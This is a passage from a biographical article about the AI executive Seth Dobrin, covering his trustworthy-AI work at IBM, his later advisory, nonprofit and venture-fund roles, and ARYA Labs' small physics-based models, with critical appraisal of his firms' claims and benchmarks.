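Dobrin had seen this problem before in mortgage lending, where a model used applicants' zip codes. Because many American neighbourhoods are divided by race, zip codes acted as a proxy for race, so the modellers removed zip codes from the model. Other variables can carry the same information, so Dobrin also advised DataIQ's readers to keep checking a model's decisions for each group they wanted to protect.

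Dobrin listed five properties of trustworthy AI:

- **Explainability:** people can understand how the system reached a decision and which factors counted.
- **Fairness:** the company monitors for bias and limits it.
- **Transparency:** the company shares information about the system with those who have a stake in it.
- **Robustness:** the system withstands threats that could make it biased or less accurate.
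- **Privacy:** the system protects people's data at every stage.

Dobrin had been concerned with explainability since at least 2018, when he warned in theCUBE's *Building predictive data analytics models is now a team sport* that the European Union's new data protection law would require companies to explain their models' decisions to auditors.

Dobrin also described to Hyperight how companies progress in governing AI. At level 0 they have no governance. At level 1 they have policies but don't enforce them, and at level 2 they add common metrics and a monitoring tool. At level 3 they use a single catalogue to trace each model back to its data. At level 4 software records this information automatically, and at the final level it also enforces the policies. The scale is practical, but it measures how well a company applies its rules, not whether the rules are good. Its top levels also rely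 on the kind of software that IBM sold.

Dobrin was a member of IBM's AI Ethics Board, which decided difficult cases. Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer, co-chaired it. The two discussed its work in *How a human-centered approach is building trustworthy AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast Smart Talks with IBM that IBM paid for. One example was cameras that detect people without face masks. It was acceptable to flag that someone in an area had no mask, but not to identify a stranger from a database without consent. Matching the face to a known employee fell in between, and such a case would go to the board. Dobrin and Montgomery said that the board could require teams to change their projects and had stopped some deals.

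Most of what Dobrin published about trustworthy AI in this period was company policy. His answers in Tech Wire Asia (2021) repeat whole sentences from a statement he and Montgomery wrote for IBM's newsroom. The answers are good evidence of IBM's position, but not of which ideas were his.

### Consumer AI and the sceptics

At a technology conference in June 2022, Dobrin said that IBM "doesn't do consumer AI". The Next Web's *IBM's human-centered approach is the only big tech blueprint* (2022) reported his reasoning. He called large models such as GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E 2, which makes images, "toys" that could produce nonsense or hate speech and might reveal private information. IBM's customers were businesses such as banks, which could not take those risks. IBM was building similar models, but it selected the training data and applied its own conditions before using that data.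 Dobrin also told start-ups to be ready for regulation.

The article was extremely favourable and predicted that IBM would become the leader of the global AI community under Dobrin's "so-far expert leadership". The Next Web had also organised the conference where he spoke, and the article included no test of IBM's models or data.

Grace (2022) responded to the article in a short post on a technology blog, *IBM Seeks to Avoid Groundhog Day in AI/ML*. Grace asked whether IBM meant to deliver its AI "via news releases and PR" and ended with "can they deliver?" The post offers no evidence against IBM, but the question was fair because the article had relied on what Dobrin said on stage.

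Dobrin correctly identified the models' faults, but he was wrong to call the models toys. Less than six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, and it quickly became one of the most popular consumer products ever. Businesses then adopted the same kind of model, which still had those faults.

IBM continued to focus on business customers. In a later episode of IBM's *Smart Talks*, the IBM software executive Kareem Yusuf discussed foundation models, which companies can adapt to many tasks, and how platforms such as IBM's watsonx could help businesses use AI at scale. Gayton (2026), in *IBM's enterprise AI operating model takes shape*, writes that IBM now combines hybrid cloud, trusted data and governance with tools for coordinating AI agents. This is similar to the strategy Dobrin described in 2021. But IBM did not become the leader in AI, and other companies build the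 most capable models.

### The claim of billions

Dobrin's biography on Creativity4Better credits him with realising "billions of dollars and cost savings for IBM and its clients" as chief data officer. It gives no breakdown, and no publicly available figure supports the claim. DataIQ's 2023 profile, *Seth Dobrin's path to power*, attributes the billions to his work at "other Fortune 500 companies", apparently excluding IBM. The Org's profile had attributed them to his work at Monsanto.

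His own valuation of the Elite team's work gives a sense of scale. If all 130 engagements had been worth the maximum, IBM would have given away:

130 × $200,000 = $26 million

This measures the labour, not the benefit to clients, which could have been far larger. One better drilling decision at ExxonMobil might have been worth hundreds of millions. But counting that benefit would require evidence that ExxonMobil made a better decision, and its geophysicists would also deserve credit.

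### Departure in 2022

Dobrin left IBM between mid-June 2022, when he spoke at the conference as IBM's chief AI officer, and September 8, when his new firm, Qantm AI, issued a press release carried by RICentral (2022). The firm said he had left to form his own company and gave no other reason. By November the Responsible AI Institute (2022) was calling him IBM's former Global Chief AI Officer. IBM does not seem to have publicly explained his departure.

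IBM does not seem to have named a successor to Dobrin. The most similar appointment came three years later, when Radha Plumb, formerly the US Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, became IBM's vice president of AI-First Transformation. CDO Magazine's *Former DOD CDAO Radha Plumb Joins IBM to Lead 'AI‑First' Transformation* (2025) describes her job as spreading AI across IBM's technology, consulting, operations and corporate divisions. That resembles part of Dobrin's role, but the title is different and the magazine does not present Plumb as his replacement.

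### How common the role has become

IBM later studied the position that Dobrin had been the first to hold there. In early 2025 its research institute, with Oxford Economics and the Dubai Future Foundation, surveyed more than 600 chief AI officers or equivalents in 22 countries. IBM's *CAIOs Key to AI Success* (2025) reports that 26% of organisations had a chief AI officer. That figure must come from other data, which the release does not explain, because a survey of people who hold the job can't show how many organisations have one. About 73% of the officers had a background in data, as Dobrin did.

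According to the release, organisations with a chief AI officer also got a 10% higher return on their AI spending. The officers may not have caused the difference, since companies that were already good at AI may be more likely to appoint one. 68% of the officers said they started AI projects even when they couldn't measure the effects, which makes any figure for returns doubtful. IBM sells AI software and advice to these executives.

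The role then spread quickly, if IBM's figures are comparable. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and found that 76% of organisations had a chief AI officer, compared with 26% the year before. The 50-point increase probably includes many existing executives who took on a new title.

Chief AI officers often have limited authority. In 2025, 61% said they controlled their organisation's AI budget, but a further survey that IBM published in November 2026 found that only 18% had full control over AI investment decisions (*IBM Study*, 2026). Full control is a stricter test, so the two figures don't prove a decline. In *Chief AI Officers are now a common sight in businesses*, Hale (2026) concluded from the newer survey that the officers often have little real power.

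## Adviser, founder and investor after IBM

Dobrin has held at least five roles since leaving IBM in 2022, some at the same time. The press releases and profiles that describe them cover the launch of ventures more fully than their results or endings.

### Qantm AI and the book

Dobrin founded the advisory firm Qantm AI in 2022. It first registered in Dubai, and by March 2025 it was issuing press releases from Ridgefield, Connecticut.

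According to the firm's own announcement, published in CDO Magazine as *IBM VP Departs to Found Qantm AI in Dubai* (2023), Qantm examines how mature a client's technology is and derives a technology strategy from the client's corporate strategy. It then draws up a roadmap and builds the projects in cycles that should each show measurable value within six weeks. IBM's Data Science Elite team had worked to a similar timetable.

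In a later DataIQ profile, probably from 2024, Dobrin said the work begins with an assessment of the client's readiness for AI. The strategy discussions then cover how technology can advance the business, what governance it needs, and whether its people have the right knowledge and skills.

For example, an insurer might want to keep more customers. A model that speeds up claims would serve that goal directly, so it would rank above a chatbot that drafts internal memos, even if the chatbot were easier to build. If the claims data sat in ten incompatible systems, the roadmap would have to start with that data. This example is invented because Qantm names no clients in its descriptions. Qantm also doesn't explain there how it chooses between projects that serve the strategy equally well.

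The announcement also credits Dobrin with guiding more than 100 of the world's largest companies. That number is close to the Elite team's client count, so it probably includes his IBM colleagues' work.

In the book *AI iQ for a Human-Focused Future*, Dobrin again argued for putting business strategy before technology. The 264-page book, published by CRC Press, has chapters on tangible value, culture and organisational structure. The bookseller Booktopia dates the hardcover to July 18, 2024, but the publisher's page has a 2025 copyright date.

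Qantm used the book's name for its training too. Dobrin told DataIQ that the rise of generative AI had led the firm to offer education for senior leaders. An image caption in Qantm AI's *Dr. Seth Dobrin Launches First-Ever Global AI Venture Fund* (2025) advertises an "AI iQ EU AI Act Article 4 Readiness Program". Article 4 of the Act took effect on February 2, 2025, about a month before the release. It required companies that provide or use AI systems to take steps to give staff enough knowledge of AI for their work. It did not prescribe a course or certificate, so companies could comply without buying a programme like Qantm's. The release does not describe what the programme taught or who took it.

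### The Responsible AI Institute

Dobrin had advised the Responsible AI Institute since April 2021, around the start of his time as IBM's Global Chief AI Officer. The institute is a nonprofit that assesses AI systems and the organisations that use them. Its founders in 2017 included the University of Texas at Austin, the insurers USAA and Anthem, and the software company CognitiveScale. On November 9, 2022, the institute announced that Dobrin had become its president and a board member. His task was to persuade companies to adopt its certification, while Ashley Casovan remained executive director.

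He explained the plan a few weeks later in AI Business' *Former IBM AI Chief on New Nonprofit Role, Responsible AI Outlook*. The basic tool was the conformity assessment, which checks an organisation or an AI system against a list of requirements. The institute was adding "cartridges", extra requirements for particular uses. A company could use the same assessment in three ways:

- **Self-assessment:** its own staff check the system.
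- **Second-party review:** the company brings in someone else to check its staff's work.
- **Certification audit:** an auditor checks the system for formal certification.

The institute had concentrated on audits until Dobrin and his colleagues concluded that few organisations were ready for them. He compared the new approach with SOC 2, an audit of software companies' data security. The comparison fits the sequence, since companies often review themselves before a SOC 2 audit. But customers trust a SOC 2 report because an independent accountant issues it, and a self-assessment doesn't provide that assurance.

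The institute was finishing a pilot on automated lending in Canada and planned another in which a prospective auditor would use its assessment alongside a standards body. Lending was a sensible place to start because Dobrin had already seen a mortgage model use zip codes as a stand-in for race. A cartridge for lending could require an auditor to test for this.

Dobrin told AI Business that regulation was "going to be required" because AI was so powerful. Without it, he argued, AI could speed up the bad decisions people had made in the past. He praised Microsoft, IBM, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Walmart for supporting responsible AI. AWS and the consulting firm BCG had just joined the institute, which extended its reach but meant that some of its members sold AI or advice about it.

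He wanted the institute's assessments to become the "de facto standard", but there is little sign that they did. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023, and companies can be certified against it. The institute was still active in 2026, when it awarded the chipmaker AMD a badge for its AI governance. The badge covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether each of its AI systems is fair or safe.

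Dobrin had probably left the institute by May 9, 2024, when a press release from 1infinity Ventures (2024) grouped his "tenure" there with his time at IBM. If so, he was president for at most 18 months. However, the release is loosely worded, and no exact departure date is available.

### Trustwise

By 2023, Dobrin was also chief executive of Trustwise. The company helped organisations adopt generative AI safely and securely, according to DataIQ's profile from that year. Dobrin had warned of generative AI's faults while at IBM. He told DataIQ that most organisations' data maturity was "disappointingly low" and that generative AI would make the problem worse.

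His tenure at Trustwise was probably short. The later DataIQ profile introduces him only as chief executive of Qantm AI, and his account of his career in that profile goes straight from IBM to Qantm. It is unclear what Trustwise achieved under him.

The job overlapped with his presidency of the institute. An undated biography on Creativity4Better lists him as chief executive of Trustwise, president of the institute and founder of Qantm AI, all in the present tense. Manoj Saxena, a former IBM executive, both founded Trustwise and chaired the institute.

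The overlap created a potential conflict of interest. The institute set requirements for trustworthy AI, while Trustwise sold a product to help make AI trustworthy. A president who ran both could favour requirements that the product met, or steer organisations that failed an assessment towards the company. Competitors might also hesitate to show the institute how their systems worked. None of this is evidence that Dobrin did anything improper. The usual safeguards are to disclose the interest and keep him out of decisions that affected Trustwise or its customers, but it is unclear whether the institute used them.

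### 1infinity Ventures and Silicon Sands

Dobrin then moved into investment. 1infinity Ventures was to be a venture capital fund, which invests in young companies in exchange for shares. Its partner, Silicon Sands, was a venture studio, which helps to create the companies as well. Silicon Sands Venture Studios named four people behind the fund:

- **Seth Dobrin**
- **Jiazi Guo**, chief executive of ETZ, which put cryptocurrency into retirement accounts
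- **Cyrus Hodes**, a co-founder of the AI company Stability AI and a former adviser to the UAE's AI minister
- **Atticus Francken**, who had worked in renewable energy finance and public policy

The launch release called the collaboration an "unprecedented alliance", although the two organisations were closely related. By March 2025 they shared a press contact, who also handled Qantm AI's announcements.

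The partners said they would back start-ups that combined high returns with high ethical standards. In the May 2024 release, they argued that competition between AI companies rewards short-term gains and puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A fund that paid for safety could in principle ease that pressure. They also objected that decisions about AI were concentrated in rich countries, especially in North America. Dobrin has similarly argued against "technological colonialism", by which he means deploying the same AI around the world without regard for local cultures and ethics.

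The fund's announced size fell by 70% from its original target. MyChesCo's *1infinity Venture Aims to Raise $500 Million for Responsible AI Fund* reported that the fund would invest in companies from their earliest stage through Series B, usually the second major funding round, and was expected to "close soon", meaning formally accept its investors' commitments. On March 25, 2025, 1infinity Ventures' *$150M+ One of a Kind Fund directly accepts crypto assets* (2025) announced the smaller fund. It claimed $125 million in commitments from family offices, governments and businesses, but named none of them.

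A commitment is a promise to pay when the fund asks for money, so the fund may not have received the $125 million. The releases do not name any company that 1infinity invested in. They mention $300 million in the "investment pipeline" and dozens of companies "lined up", which are possible deals. A private fund that raises money in the United States normally files a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report its first sale. A Form D would be stronger evidence than a press release, although it would not show how the fund had spent the money.

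By late March 2025 the sales pitch had also changed, and its main selling point was that investors could contribute Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies without first converting them to ordinary money. Dobrin said this removed friction, costs and tax implications. But start-ups generally need ordinary money to pay salaries and suppliers, so someone still has to sell the cryptocurrency. According to the release, investments would go through a three-stage review based on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the stages were not explained.

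The firm's claims to be first also changed. In its launch release, it called itself the first global venture fund focused on generative AI and dedicated to responsible innovation. In its March 2025 releases, it called itself the "first global responsible AI fund" and the first AI fund friendly to cryptocurrency investors. These were the firm's own descriptions, and their many qualifiers make the claims less meaningful. SCAI's *Cyrus HODES* (2025), a page from a Singapore government conference on AI, still listed Hodes as a general partner in April 2025. It is unclear whether the fund ever closed.

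### ARYA Labs and small specialised models

In July 2025, Dobrin co-founded ARYA Labs with Lukasz Chmiel, its chief technology officer. Dobrin is chief executive, according to his speaker profile for a 2026 hotel investment conference. ARYA is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. It develops world models, which predict how a system such as a machine or a chemical process will change.

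The company is built around an argument that Dobrin also makes in his newsletter, *Silicon Sands News*. In *Worlds Over Words*, from May 2026, he wrote that "domain specificity beats generality". For example, a model specialized in the chemical reactions in a drug factory is more useful there than a general-purpose one. He argued that language models learn how people describe the physical world, which is different from learning how it works.

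*ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes the alternative in detail. The system combines "nano models" with 10,000 to 100,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large language models have billions or more. One nano model might calculate how heat crosses a surface, and another how a beam bends. A central program runs only the models a task requires.

Some of these models simply solve an equation. For a beam fixed at one end with a weight at the other, the textbook formula is:

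deflection = F × L³ / (3 × E × I)

Here F is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a number that depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. A steel bar one metre long and two centimetres square bends by about 12.5 millimetres under a load of 100 newtons (about the weight of 10 kilograms). The solver needs no training data and returns the same answer every time. Engineers can reuse it because it works equally well for a bridge or a spacecraft.

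Dobrin and Chmiel also claim that each small model can train in under 20 seconds and that engineers can add one without retraining the rest. They say deleting a model removes the information it learned, whereas removing information from a large network is very hard. When a learned model's prediction is too far from a solver's answer, the system uses the solver's answer.

This safeguard has a gap. According to the paper, learned models are useful for interactions that take too much computation to solve from first principles while the system is running, but in those cases there may be no exact answer to check the prediction against.

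The paper's own benchmarks show where the approach works and where it doesn't:

| Benchmark | Task | ARYA | Best rival in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Answering formal questions about cause and effect | 99.89% | 87.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| PhysReason | Solving physics problems | 73.3 | 56.8 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| CausalBench | Finding causes in data | 74.5% | 82.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| BigCodeBench | Writing short programs | 80.5% | 88.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
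| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs in real software | 0% | 55.0% (Devin) |

ARYA did best on problems that a program can turn into equations or formal rules. It failed on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix real software. That work requires broad knowledge and many connected decisions, so the failure is the strongest evidence against preferring small models in general. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their system does not replace language models for this work.

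ARYA's BigCodeBench score is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, ARYA treated "canonical solutions" as if they were laws of physics. In a coding benchmark, that term normally means the reference answers. If ARYA had access to them, its score is not comparable with that of a model that had to write the programs itself.

Other writers support a milder version of Dobrin's view. Language Log's *Little Models, Language and otherwise* cites a 2025 paper that recommends groups of small models for repetitive, specialised tasks. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that a recent Gemma model scored about 65% on a general-knowledge test where GPT-3, which is 58 times larger, had scored about 44%. But he finds that larger models are more accurate and stay coherent for longer when they work as agents. The Gemma model also has about 3 billion parameters, at least 30,000 times as many as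 a nano model, so its success is little evidence of how well ARYA's design works.

Companies can use both. A large model can interpret an engineer's request and then call a specialised solver to do the calculation.

### The claim of "near-infinite" accuracy

In June 2026, Dobrin and Chmiel released a second paper, which Dobrin explained in *Right Once Drift Wrong*, another issue of his newsletter. The paper responded to a proof by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero about a leading type of world model, which learns from data. They showed that such a model is guaranteed to recover the true variables of a system only if those variables follow a bell curve and tend to return gently to an average. Dobrin argued that in other systems the model has a small bias that builds up as it predicts further ahead.

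In a separate benchmark, one such model planned correctly about half the time in normal conditions, but only about 12% of the time when the agent changed colour and 6% when the background changed. Dobrin acknowledged that this supports his criticism of learned models but does not show that ARYA's models are better.

His alternative is to run the known laws of physics forward. He said the only error at each step is then the computer's rounding error, about 1 part in 10¹⁶. If these errors simply add up, and the user can accept a total error of 1 part in 1,000, the model could run for:

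10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁶ = 10¹³ steps

That matches the ten trillion steps advertised in ARYA Labs' *An A.I. Architecture Worth Billions Has a Mathematical Ceiling, New Proofs Show* (2026). The company also used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify the algebra at the core of four theorems.

Even if the mathematics is correct, the practical claim can be too strong, because rounding is rarely the main source of error in engineering. Many physical equations have no exact solution, so software has to approximate them in small steps. Measurements are imperfect too. If an engineer measures the steel bar's length wrongly by 0.1%, the solver will return the same wrong deflection every time, off by about 0.3%, which is some 30 trillion times the rounding error.

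Dobrin himself stated two other limits. The method needs known laws, and it cannot overcome chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, as in the weather. One of his examples, a child who might run into the road in front of a self-driving car, shows how much the first limit matters. Physics can predict the child's path after a jump, but no known equation predicts the decision to jump.

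He disclosed in that issue that he had founded ARYA Labs and had an interest in the result. This matters because the newsletter advises investors on the market in which his company competes.

### Deployment and present roles

ARYA's evidence of commercial use is weaker than its technical claims. Dobrin and Chmiel report 111,572 nano models in production, but the models they count in their seven case studies total only about 225. They call a simulation of a NASA telescope a "production environment", then explain that it was a demonstration for NASA based on public data.

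The speaker profile goes further, saying that ARYA's models "cannot hallucinate" and that the company serves sectors where "probabilistic AI is illegal". Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a general ban, though both regulate some uses of AI in these sectors. A system that always follows its equations can still be wrong if someone chooses the wrong equation or enters bad data.

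ARYA has at least one announced customer. TechIntelPro's *AIBotics Partners with ARYA AI Labs for Deterministic World Models* (2026) reported in May that AIBotics, a robotics company, had agreed to a five-year subscription. The two companies also plan an equally owned joint venture for consumer products. The announcement gives no price. A related company, Ehave, received the right to take part in ARYA's future fundraising, so the deal was not purely a software sale.

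Dobrin was still running ARYA Labs and writing the newsletter in June 2026. The newsletter's front page shows over 29,000 subscribers, while the speaker profile gives a combined readership of more than 50,000 for the newsletter and his book. His other posts are harder to confirm. An undated profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals still lists him as chief executive of Qantm AI, but the last dated evidence of his work at Qantm and 1infinity is from March 2025, four months before he co-founded ARYA.
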